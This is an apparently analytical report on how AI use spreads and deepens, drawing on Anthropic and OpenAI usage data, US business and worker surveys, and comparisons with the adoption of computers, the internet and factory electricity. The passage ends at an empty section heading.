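In June 2026 Anthropic compared products by rating how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Conversations in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in the chat app and Cowork, an agent for office work. Roughly two thirds of the difference arose because people using Claude Code delegated more of the work when doing the same kind of task. For blog posts, for instance, the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

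Model choice doesn't fully account for this. Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, the most capable class of model in the comparison, far more often than chats did. But when Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet, a cheaper model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. So a new product may increase delegation even if the underlying model doesn't improve, although people who choose a coding agent may already be more willing to delegate.

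### What people use Claude for

Software work is the largest category. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, down from 37% a year earlier. They made up a larger share of API traffic, 46% in November 2025. The most common task in both was correcting errors in software, which accounted for 6% of conversations and a tenth of API records.

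Chat use has otherwise become more varied and more casual. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The work share barely moved, from 46% to 45% according to The Decoder, because a drop in coursework offset most of the rise in personal use.

Anthropic also values each task at the average hourly wage of the Americans who do it for a living. The average fell from $49.30 to $47.90 over the same three months. Newcomers who ask about sports results pull the average down even if programmers carry on as before, so the fall doesn't show that existing users had found less valuable work for Claude.

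People's schedules still shape the traffic. In spring 2026, personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and Anthropic found similar patterns in Claude Code and the API. That fits Ramp's finding that most token use follows the working week. But Anthropic's figures are shares of each day's conversations, so they don't show how much total use drops at weekends.

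The June report also found that work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), followed by explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). Most of these are parts of a job that a person then has to check, send or act on.

According to the index, 49% of occupations have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. This figure measures breadth, since Anthropic counts every task that has appeared in any of its samples, whether Claude does most of the work or a tiny part of it. The figure hardly changed between November and February because almost every task in the February sample had appeared before. This is consistent with either slow progress or much heavier use of Claude for the same tasks.

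Traffic offers some evidence about what AI can't yet do. In the January report, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer to do alone. Benchmarks show the same pattern. However, Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Users also tend to bring it tasks they expect it to manage, so its success rate on everything they might have asked could well be lower.

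People who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks. Experienced users may have learned to use Claude better, which would mean that some benefits of existing models arrive only with practice. But the sample excludes people who had stopped using Claude, so the gap may instead exist because people who got poor results left.

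Anthropic surveyed users about what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their sessions. Their estimates were consistently higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic had seen Claude doing. The difference could mean that people don't use AI for everything it can do. It could also come from the sample, which favoured frequent users and may have included many people whose own duties suit AI better than their occupation's full list of tasks.

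More than a third of the respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The respondents were not representative of the workforce, since about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of American jobs, and only 12% were women.

### What the traffic leaves out

A category's share of use can fall even as its use grows, as with Sunday use in Ramp's data. Business and financial tasks dropped from 6% to 3% of Claude.ai use between the first report and August 2025, but Anthropic says the number of conversations in every category rose significantly. Total use must therefore have more than doubled.

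The index also counts each conversation once, however much computing it uses. Compared with the median work conversation, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens, and a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. Building one app therefore uses at least 15 times as much computing as one explanation.

A share of traffic also doesn't show what share of work AI does. In a study of scientific research that Anthropic released in November 2026, data analysis made up 33.7% of 207,049 Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis. The two percentages suggest that scientists use Claude somewhat more for analysis, relative to the time they spend on it, than for their other work, but they would be the same whether Claude did 1% of that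 analysis or half of it.

The index has no data on people and firms that don't use Claude, so it can't show an adoption rate or why some don't use it. A user who switches from ChatGPT adds to Claude traffic even if their total AI use stays the same. The API data cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they exclude businesses that reach Claude through another company's service.

Anthropic chooses the categories, runs the classifier and sells the product. It benefits if customers believe Claude does valuable work, and outsiders can't check the labels against the private conversations. But the company publishes the aggregated data and has reported several results that weaken its earlier claims, including the slower convergence between states. In 2026 it also let three outside research groups design their own studies of aggregate usage data. Such studies are a better safeguard than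 more company reports, although the researchers still depend on Anthropic's tools.

### Where other developers' data agree

Not every provider's traffic is as focused on software as Claude's. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that writing, communication and information synthesis were the most common uses of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. Claude's reputation among programmers probably explains much of the difference. A forecaster who took Claude's traffic as typical would overestimate how much of everyday AI use is coding, though software dominates business spending in Ramp's data.

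People use chatbots for many activities both at work and in private life, according to Chatterji and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT traffic and earlier research on Claude. The balance depends heavily on the product. The Decoder reports that only about 5% of Cowork sessions are personal, far below the share in Anthropic's combined figures for chat and Cowork. A rise in one chatbot's total traffic is therefore weak evidence of how much more people use AI at work.

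People in different occupations and industries use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, for different mixes of tasks, according to a 2026 study of Copilot records by Counts and colleagues. Anthropic found that differences in the share of workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation in Claude use per person between American states.

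## Spread to new users against heavier use by existing ones

Total AI use can grow because more people or firms use AI, or because those who already use it use it more. A short formula separates the two:

total use = number of potential users × share who adopt × average use per adopter

The second factor is breadth and the third is depth. Suppose 40% of 1,000 insurers use a language model, and each of these adopters uses an average of 1 million tokens a month, for a total of 400 million. A year later, 42% use a model and the average adopter uses 5 million tokens a month, so the total is 2.1 billion. Total use has grown 5.25 times, which is the growth in adoption (1.05) multiplied by the growth in use per adopter (5). Most of this growth would appear in the token seller's sales figures but not in a survey of how many insurers use a model.

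Average use per adopter can fall even when existing users are using AI more, if newcomers use it less than existing users do. For example, if 100 people go from 10 hours of AI use a month to 12, and 100 newcomers use it for one hour each, the average falls from 10 hours to 6.5. Researchers can avoid this distortion by following a fixed group of adopters over time.

### Growth among ChatGPT Enterprise customers

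Chatterji and colleagues did this with OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise. They counted output tokens, the units of text that the model writes. The total grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025. The table sets the June total at 1.

| Organisations | June 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
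| Adopted by June 2025 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Adopted later | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **All** | **1** | **7** | **6** |

Existing customers therefore account for three of the six units of growth. But the newcomers' three units also partly reflect heavier use, because they joined when everyone was using more. If the average newcomer used as many tokens in March as the average existing customer, there would be three newcomers for every four existing customers. At June's level of use per firm, those newcomers would have added only 0.75 units, and the other 5.25 units of growth would have come from heavier use per firm.

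A firm's use of ChatGPT can grow even if no employee uses it more. An insurer that signed up in May 2025 might have given it to 50 people by June and to 2,000 by the following March, which would sharply raise the firm's token count. The fourfold growth therefore combines heavier use per person with the spread of ChatGPT inside firms.

That spread is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Use sped up in early 2026 among all customers, regardless of when they had joined, even though firms that signed up in different quarters should have been at different stages of introducing the product to their staff. A more likely cause is something that affected every customer at once, such as a better model. The figures include Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but most of the growth came from other use.

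American adoption rates showed little of this acceleration. The BTOS rate rose by less than a percentage point between early January and early March 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau found that adoption increased between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

### Who the customers are

Chatterji and colleagues measured token growth among organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. They used smaller samples, taken six months after adoption, to study job titles (1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages) and tasks (973 organisations and 8.7 million messages). They also matched customers to the financial accounts of US public companies, then compared the 417 companies with usage data to 11,784 with no matching customer account. The usage data exclude personal accounts, API use and other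 developers' products, so a company counted as a non-adopter could still use Claude heavily.

Early adopters were much larger than other public companies. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for the others. Companies that had spent more per employee on research, or on overheads such as sales and management, were also more likely to adopt.

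Among companies that had adopted ChatGPT, larger ones used it less per employee, mainly because a smaller share of their staff used it in a given week. Those who did sent about as many messages each as users at smaller companies. Tokens per employee alone would not show whether the difference came from a smaller share of staff using ChatGPT or from lighter use by each user.

Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that message counts are a poor guide to importance. For example, one question from a director about a merger may matter more than 20 requests from a trainee to improve an email.

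OpenAI employs three of the paper's five authors, and the other two, academics at Columbia and the Wharton School, worked on it as paid contractors for the company. The paper reports token growth only relative to June 2025. It also uses a random sample of the matched public companies, to avoid revealing too much about OpenAI's business. Outsiders therefore can't check the totals, and OpenAI benefits from evidence that its customers are using the product more. Still, the paper doesn't claim that those customers have become more productive, and it warns against equating rapid adoption with an immediate transformation of productivity.

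### Why more tokens need not mean more work

Some of the sevenfold growth in tokens could reflect longer answers or repeated attempts. If a new model explains a policy clause in 800 words where the old one took 200, the token count roughly quadruples, but the claims handler still gets one answer. Failed drafts of a letter also add to the count.

American workers' estimates of the time they save suggest much slower progress. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate the share of all work hours that generative AI saves by asking people who used it in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. The share of hours saved rose from 1.81% in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.16% in the first quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of workers using generative AI rose from 35.1% to 43.4%.

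Time saved per adopter is the share of all work hours saved divided by the adoption rate, assuming that adopters work average hours. It started at 5.2% of their hours, ended at 5.0%, and stayed between 4.7% and 5.2%. So it barely changed during the nine months in which existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers quadrupled their token use. The two groups differ, and workers' guesses about hours saved are a rough measure, but a fourfold increase in useful work per user across the economy would probably have visibly raised this figure.

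Even when AI saves time, output may not rise. Suh and Oh asked Korean workers how AI had changed the time they spent on each task, and how much they now produced, taking their output before AI as 100. Those who had used AI in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working on average, equal to 1.4% of the whole workforce's hours. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, or practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the time saved as leisure on the job.

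That conclusion depends on workers' estimates of their own output, which many people would find hard to quantify. Random errors in those estimates would push the correlation towards zero, even if people who saved more time did produce more.

### Functions and tasks inside firms

The Census Bureau's second AI supplement measured how deeply firms use AI by counting the business functions and kinds of task they use it for. About 117,000 businesses responded between November 2025 and February 2026. The table gives the main results from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

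| Result | Share | Among |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in at least one business function | 18% (32% weighted by employment) | All firms |
| Use it in three or fewer functions | 57% | Firms that use AI in a function |
| Have workers who use AI in their tasks | 23% (41% weighted by employment) | All firms |
| Limit it to three or fewer kinds of task | 65% | Firms whose workers use generative AI for tasks |
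| Use AI only to assist with tasks | 66% | Firms that use AI |

These shares refer to different groups of firms, so we have to multiply them to find how common broad use is. If 43% of the 18% use AI in four or more functions, they make up about 8% of all American firms. The same calculation for tasks, 35% of 23%, also gives about 8%.

Firm size explains part of this low figure. A three-person accountancy practice has no separate departments for research and human resources, so it may have few functions in which to use AI. The number of functions is also a poor measure of how much AI a firm uses in each one. An insurer that uses AI to write one advertisement a month counts the same as an insurer that uses it to read every claim, because both use it in one function.

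Most uses are also modest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% used it for writing or editing, 50% to search for information or technical help, and 47% to analyse documents. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported employment decreases related to AI.

Firms that used AI in more functions, or had invested more in adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report job cuts. Workers' use of AI in their tasks had no significant link to job cuts after the researchers accounted for those two factors. How firms deploy AI is therefore probably a better early sign of labour-market effects than how many of their staff use a chatbot. The link between deployment and job cuts may not be causal, though, because a company that already plans to shrink may invest in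 AI for that reason.

### How often and for how long

In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs and 12% used it daily, so about 29% of users were daily users. Allen reports that both rates had grown by almost a third over the year, which means this share had hardly changed. By this measure, AI had spread to more workers without users becoming more likely to use it every day.

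Frequency is a coarse measure of how heavily people use AI, since someone who goes from one question a day to three hours a day counts as a daily user both before and after. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four countries how long they used AI in a typical week.

| AI use in a typical week | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% |

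The researchers assigned a number of hours to each answer and calculated an average of about 1.5 hours a week. The result depends heavily on the last group, whose answer has no upper limit. If we count the middle groups as half an hour and three hours, that group must average about eight hours for the overall average to be 1.5. It would then account for nearly 40% of all the hours. If it averaged 15 hours instead, the overall average would be about two. A similar survey of around 3,000 American employees in December 2025 gave an average of 1.8 hours.

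We can apply the formula to the British executives' hours because they answered the question twice. Between early 2025 and the following winter, their average rose from 0.9 hours a week to 1.4. The share who used AI rose 36%, from 55% to 75%. Hours per user rose about 14%, from about 1.6 to 1.9, although the published averages are rounded, so the true increase could be anywhere from 4% to 25%. Even at the top of that range, new users contributed more to the growth than heavier use did. The share of British firms using AI rose by only 16% over the same period, so much of the spread among the people running them doesn't show up in the rate for firms.

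Even statistics that sound like measures of depth can rise because of new users alone. The FRED Blog reports that the share of all American work hours in which workers use generative AI has risen steadily, and cites this as one sign that workers are using AI more. But the share would also rise if more people started using AI while existing users kept the same habits. It combines the second and third factors of the formula, so an analyst has to divide it by the adoption rate to find depth.

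Figures for single occupations are even less reliable. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, put the share for scientists at 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.1% in the second. Scientists probably did start using AI for more of their work, but swings this large also suggest that the survey reaches few scientists each quarter.

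### Which margin to watch

New users can increase total use only until everyone has adopted. When 5% of workers use a technology, new users alone can increase total use 20-fold. At 45%, the rate for American workers in the second quarter of 2026, they can increase it only 2.2-fold. If all American workers used AI throughout a 40-hour week, total hours would be about 22 times the total implied by the average of 1.8 hours per worker. New users could account for a factor of 2.2, and heavier use would have to account for the remaining factor of ten.

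The adoption rate is most informative early on, when the main uncertainty is whether anyone beyond a few enthusiasts finds the technology worth using. Average use per adopter is less informative at that stage because enthusiasts' habits are a poor guide to everyone else's. Once around half of potential users have adopted the technology, most of the possible growth is in heavier use by existing users, and the adoption rate can stay flat while the economic effects are just beginning.

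Adoption rates become less informative at different times for different groups. The BTOS rate, which stood at 25.0% of American firms in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, can still help show whether AI is reaching ordinary small businesses. Among the largest employers, where executives report very high adoption, a rise of a few more percentage points would add little to what a forecaster already knows.

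Wide adoption may also lead to heavier use later. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their work tasks than newer users did. If experience is the reason, many of the workers who started in 2026 will use it more heavily in 2027, even if the models don't improve. But the earlier users may have been keener from the start, in which case newcomers won't necessarily catch up.

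A good measure of depth would record how much work gets done with AI and how much human time that work still takes. Hours of use will become a worse measure as AI works more independently. A claims handler who spends 20 minutes checking an agent's decisions on 100 claims uses AI for less time than a colleague who spends an hour perfecting one letter with it, but the agent has done far more work. An insurer could better measure depth by the share of claims it settles with AI, the staff time per claim with and without AI, and the share of decisions that someone later has to correct.

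Researchers would also need to follow the same firms over several years, including firms that don't use AI, and publish the spread of results as well as the average. The Korean survey comes closest to collecting the right data because it asked about both time and output for each task. But Suh and Oh surveyed workers only once, in mid-2025, and had no employer records to check their answers against.

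## How AI's spread compares with earlier technologies

Surveys of AI use go back only a few years, so forecasters often look to older technologies to judge how quickly AI will spread and how long its effects will take to appear. AI seems to be spreading faster than the computer and the internet did, but the history of electricity suggests that the gains can take a long time to arrive even when adoption is fast.

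### The computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet by adapting a question from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. In October 1984 the survey began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. In August and November 2024 the economists asked the same about generative AI.

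The comparison counts years from the first mass-market product for computers (the IBM PC, August 1981) and for generative AI (ChatGPT, November 2022). For the internet, it counts from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation closed its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic.

| Share of Americans who use it | Generative AI, year 2 | Computer, year 3 | Internet, year 2 |
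|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 39.6% | about 20% | about 20% |
| For work (employed people only) | 26.5% | 25% | no data |
| Outside work | 33.7% | 5% | no data |

The internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate that generative AI reached in two, and the computer took about 12, according to a St. Louis Fed blog post (2024).

Nearly all of AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work. The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that, at work, AI had spread about as fast as the computer. The journal version raised the estimates for late 2024 from 40% to 45% for use anywhere and from 23% to 27% for weekly use at work, and concluded that AI had spread faster than the computer at work too.

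Newer data support that conclusion. The October 1984 survey took place 38 months after the IBM PC went on sale, and ChatGPT had been out for the same length of time by January 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, 43.4% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used computers for their jobs in 1984.

### What the comparison depends on

The starting dates are debatable, and Bick and colleagues chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. They acknowledge that three popular computers, including the Apple II, came out in 1977. Counting from 1977, the 1984 survey falls in year seven, and computer adoption looks much slower.

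AI's lead in overall use holds as long as we choose the technologies' start dates in the same way. Generative AI could also be dated from 2020, when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers, which would put the 2024 surveys in year four. The internet had probably reached about a third of Americans by its own fourth year, so AI's lead over it would shrink from 20 points to six or seven. But anyone who dates AI from a product for developers should also date the internet from before 1995.

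Free access matters more. In the 1980s a household had to buy an expensive computer, and in the 1990s it needed a modem and a subscription to get online. By the time ChatGPT appeared, about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access and could try the chatbot for free. Measures of AI's adoption speed leave out the years people spent buying computers and connections, although AI could not have spread so fast without those purchases.

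An employer that bought a computer in 1984 presumably expected it to be worth the price, whereas a worker can try a free chatbot without expecting much from it. Bick and colleagues similarly warn that equal adoption rates at work don't imply equal benefits.

The comparison also counts any use as adoption. In late 2024, 26.5% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but only 9% had used it every workday in the previous week. On the days they used it, about two thirds of users spent less than an hour on it. There are no matching figures for 1984 because the questions about frequency were new. If nearly everyone who used a computer at work used it daily, as secretaries with word processors probably did, then computers were well ahead of AI in daily use at the same age. Even in November 2025, only 12% of workers used generative AI daily.

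Generative AI has reached more people sooner than the computer or the internet did. It is unknown whether people also began using it for work sooner.

### Adoption lags across countries

Two earlier technologies are a small sample. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used data from 1820 to 2003 to estimate adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They define the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. This lag ends much earlier than the diffusion lag, which runs until the technology is in wide productive use.

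There is often no record of when a technology arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how its use grew afterward. In their model, use grows quickly just after arrival and then slows. If steamship tonnage is still climbing steeply in one country but has flattened in another, the first country probably started later. They estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Their estimates are 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. About a third of all their estimates were too implausible or imprecise to use.

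The average adoption lag among the rest was 47 years and the median was 35. The lag shrank by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

In the World Intellectual Property Organization paper *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies, with data up to 2023.

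| Technology | Year of invention, as dated in the paper | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies arrived much faster than electricity, but solar power and electric vehicles did not, even though they are fairly recent. This is again partly because of the choice of start date. The paper dates electric vehicles from a General Motors prototype, decades before most people could buy a good electric car.

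The very short lags at the bottom of the table overstate how fast those technologies spread. The 4G data count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The data also end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 can't have a measured lag of more than 14 years, and the average leaves out the countries that will adopt it last.

The downward trend in lags can't continue in a straight line. ChatGPT appeared 39 years after 1983, the date used for the internet. A decline of 4.3 years per decade would make ChatGPT's lag about 17 years shorter than the internet's, which is impossible because the internet's lag was only six years. Fink and colleagues instead fit a constant percentage decline of about 1.1% for each later year of invention, which would shorten the lag by about a third over the same 39 years.

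Measured from ChatGPT's release, the adoption lag for generative AI in the United States is practically zero. That short lag is little help in predicting how heavily Americans will use AI, because technologies that arrive early aren't always used heavily. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries narrowed, but the gap in how widely they eventually used the technologies grew.

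### Electricity in factories

Electricity is the best-known case of a long delay between a technology's adoption and its productivity gains. The economic historian David (1990) wrote in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that observers in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the horsepower driving American factory machinery, and 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

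*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains how factories used electricity in the meantime. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

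The first factory owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The biggest change came when they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive.

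David and Wright (1999) write in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that unit drive made it practical to redesign factories. Owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster, and they could rebuild one department without shutting down the others.

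The table combines electricity's share of factory power, taken from David and from David and Wright, with Devine's productivity index for American manufacturing (1879 = 100).

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the 20 years to 1919, while electricity went from a rarity to the main source of factory power, and by 72% in the next ten years. The largest gains were therefore still to come in 1919, when electricity's share of factory power alone would have suggested that most of the change was over.

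Factory owners who waited to electrify may have had good reason. David and Wright argue that replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable, and that electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. They also warn against attributing the productivity surge of the 1920s entirely to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and firms were investing heavily in new plant. But productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and those that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital. Electricity was therefore probably a major cause of the surge, but the four decades between Edison's first sales of power and the productivity gains are a poor estimate of how long AI will take to produce similar gains.

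### Fitting an S-curve to AI adoption

Another way to forecast AI's spread is to extend its own curve. Economists usually describe an S-curve with the logistic formula, which the economist Zvi Griliches applied in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here y is the adoption rate at time t. K is the ceiling, the rate at which adoption levels off. The speed is r, and m is the midpoint, the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling. The formula can also be written as:

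ln(y / (K − y)) = r(t − m)

The fraction on the left is the number of firms that have adopted divided by the number that eventually will but haven't yet. Its logarithm rises by r every year, so if we assume a ceiling, we can calculate the speed and the midpoint from two readings.

The six-round averages of the BTOS rate are the best readings to use. The first average was 17.9%, centred on late December 2025. The last one before the Census Bureau changed its term for AI was 23.3%, centred 0.69 years later, at the end of August 2026.

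| Step | If the ceiling is 100% | If the ceiling is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm in December 2025 | ln(17.9 / 82.1) = −1.52 | ln(17.9 / 22.1) = −0.21 |
| Logarithm in August 2026 | ln(23.3 / 76.7) = −1.19 | ln(23.3 / 16.7) = 0.33 |
| Speed | 0.33 / 0.69 = 0.48 a year | 0.54 / 0.69 = 0.79 a year |
| Midpoint | 50% of firms, February 2029 | 20% of firms, March 2026 |
| Adoption rate in February 2029 | 50% | 36% |
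| Growth at that point | 12 points a year | under 3 points a year |

Two adoption curves can pass exactly through the same two readings and still diverge by early 2029. If adoption levels off at 100% of American firms, half of them use AI by then and adoption is growing at its fastest, whereas if it levels off at 40%, just over a third use AI and growth has almost stopped.

The readings in between don't show which curve fits better. For early June 2026 the curves give 21.4% and 21.5%, a difference smaller than the margin of error of a six-round average. The actual figure was 20.8%, much further from both curves than they are from each other. The curves are also close for the two weeks ending 1 November, at 24.8% and 24.6%, compared with 25.0% in the survey under its new wording.

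No logistic curve fits the BTOS averages well. Percentage growth on a logistic curve slows from the start, whatever the ceiling, but the averages grew by 6%, then 10%, then 12%. Better AI models or chance might explain the acceleration. The acceleration is weak evidence against a ceiling of 40%, because on that curve the percentage-point gains should have started to shrink after March.

The dates are also sensitive to which data we use. If we had used a rise from 18% to 22% over the eight months to July 2026, the curve with a 100% ceiling would have reached 50% around the end of 2029. Slightly newer data moved that date forward by about ten months.

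Early data can't determine the ceiling, because curves with very different ceilings are almost the same near the bottom. By the end of August 2027 these two would be about three points apart, at 33% and 30%, so another year of data could begin to separate them if the survey wording stays the same. Distinguishing a 60% ceiling from a 100% ceiling would take longer, since those curves would still be only about one point apart by then.

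The logistic curve's ceiling may also move as AI improves, and the curve suits only the share of firms that use AI. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow a logistic curve once the data include how much each adopter uses them. Predicting the growth of AI use in hours or tokens therefore requires a different model.

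### Will AI spread faster than its predecessors?

The best-supported reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies is that people can use it cheaply on devices they already own. Early use outside work was much higher for AI than for computers, which fits this explanation, as do the short adoption lags of other digital technologies. Prices are also falling, at least for the businesses in Ramp's data.

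AI suppliers can also improve their product without waiting for customers to replace anything. A software company can switch all its customers to a better model overnight, whereas a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install it. Use rose simultaneously among old and new ChatGPT Enterprise customers in early 2026, which is consistent with this, but nobody has shown that a better model caused the rise. There is even less evidence that AI will help with its own deployment. If it does so on a large scale, earlier technologies will be a poor basis for predicting how AI spreads, because they could not help plan their own installation.

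The history of electricity is strong evidence that firms need to reorganise work to make good use of a new technology. The evidence that this need is holding AI back is less direct. Most firms that use AI use it in only a few functions, and executives report little effect on productivity so far, but we would see the same early on even if reorganisation later proved quick.

Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, partly because of safety requirements, laws and the time people need to learn. He points out that self-driving cars took decades to develop. That example shows that delays can be long where mistakes are dangerous, but it is weak evidence about AI that drafts emails or reviews contracts.

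He also uses the internet as a warning. Most knowledge work now depends on it, which would have sounded crazy when the internet was new, yet he thinks it has had only a small effect on productivity. If he is right, AI could become part of nearly every office job without transforming the economy. But the internet mainly moves information between people, and an AI system that can do the work itself could have much larger effects.

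A forecaster can accept both the case for speed and the case for delay, because the first rests mostly on data about how soon people start using a technology and the second mostly on data about how long it takes to produce economic gains. AI's rapid early adoption is a good reason to expect most workers to use it sooner than they came to use computers, but a much weaker reason to expect large economic gains to follow more quickly once they do.

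## Whether friction or missing capability keeps AI unused

Most firms that use AI use it for only a few functions, and most American firms say they don't use it at all. If friction explains this limited use, AI could already do much more of the work reliably at a worthwhile price, but if AI lacks the necessary capabilities, firms would gain little from using it more.

The two explanations affect forecasts of when AI will become capable in different ways. Suppose a model gets 90% of decisions right in a test on insurance claims, but few insurers use it. If friction is the reason, few insurers would use the model even if it were as good as its score, so low use is weak evidence of how good AI is. If missing capability is the reason, the model handles real claims less well than its score suggests, and a forecaster who relied on such scores should expect capable AI later than they previously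 did.

### How friction delays use

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argued that firms must invest in reorganisation and new decision processes before a new technology makes them more productive (cited in Schubert, 2026, *Organizational Technology Ladders*). They called this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity first dips and then rises above its starting point.

| Period | Staff handling claims | Staff rebuilding the process | Claims a week | Claims per employee |
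|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| During the change | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 1,300 | 13 |

During the change, ten people develop a better way of handling claims, but official statistics mostly don't include this work as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. Later the statistics include the extra claims handled but not the earlier investment that made them possible, so they overstate productivity growth. The electrification of factories also required years of such investment. A forecaster can't tell from weak early productivity alone whether the investment will eventually pay off.

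Schubert found evidence that earlier investments affect which firms adopt AI. He compared American firms that had faced different levels of pressure from competing employers to offer remote work during the pandemic. If a firm increased the remote share of its job advertisements by 10 percentage points in 2021–22, the share mentioning generative AI was later about 0.4 percentage points higher. Remote work had led firms to build digital systems and hire people with technical and managerial skills, which they could reuse for AI. Since all these firms could buy the same models, differences in AI's capability can't explain the result. But the effect is small, and job advertisements reflect official plans better than everyday use.

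Checking AI's output also takes time. Suppose a task takes a person *w* minutes, instructing the AI and checking its answer takes *c* minutes, and the person has to start again with probability *p*. AI saves time only if:

c + pw < w

If a letter takes 30 minutes to write and 12 minutes to request and check, AI saves time as long as fewer than 60% of its drafts fail. If a claims decision also takes 30 minutes, but checking one takes 25 because the reviewer has to reread most of the file, AI saves time only if fewer than one in six decisions fail. An insurer could sensibly use the same model for letters but not for decisions. The time spent checking is friction if the insurer demands a full review even though the model makes no more mistakes than its staff, but it results from missing capability if the model makes more.

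Data access can be just as hard to classify. A model can't settle a claim if the file is in a system it can't read or privacy rules prevent the insurer from sharing it. *Lab vs. Life* adds that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. A new employee picks up this knowledge by watching colleagues and asking them questions. If the insurer never gives the AI a chance to do the same, we can call the obstacle friction, but if the AI couldn't learn that way even when given the chance, it lacks a capability.

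Regulation and procurement are clearer examples of friction. A law may require a person to sign each decision, and a security review or contract negotiation can take months however good the model is.

### Patel's case for missing capability

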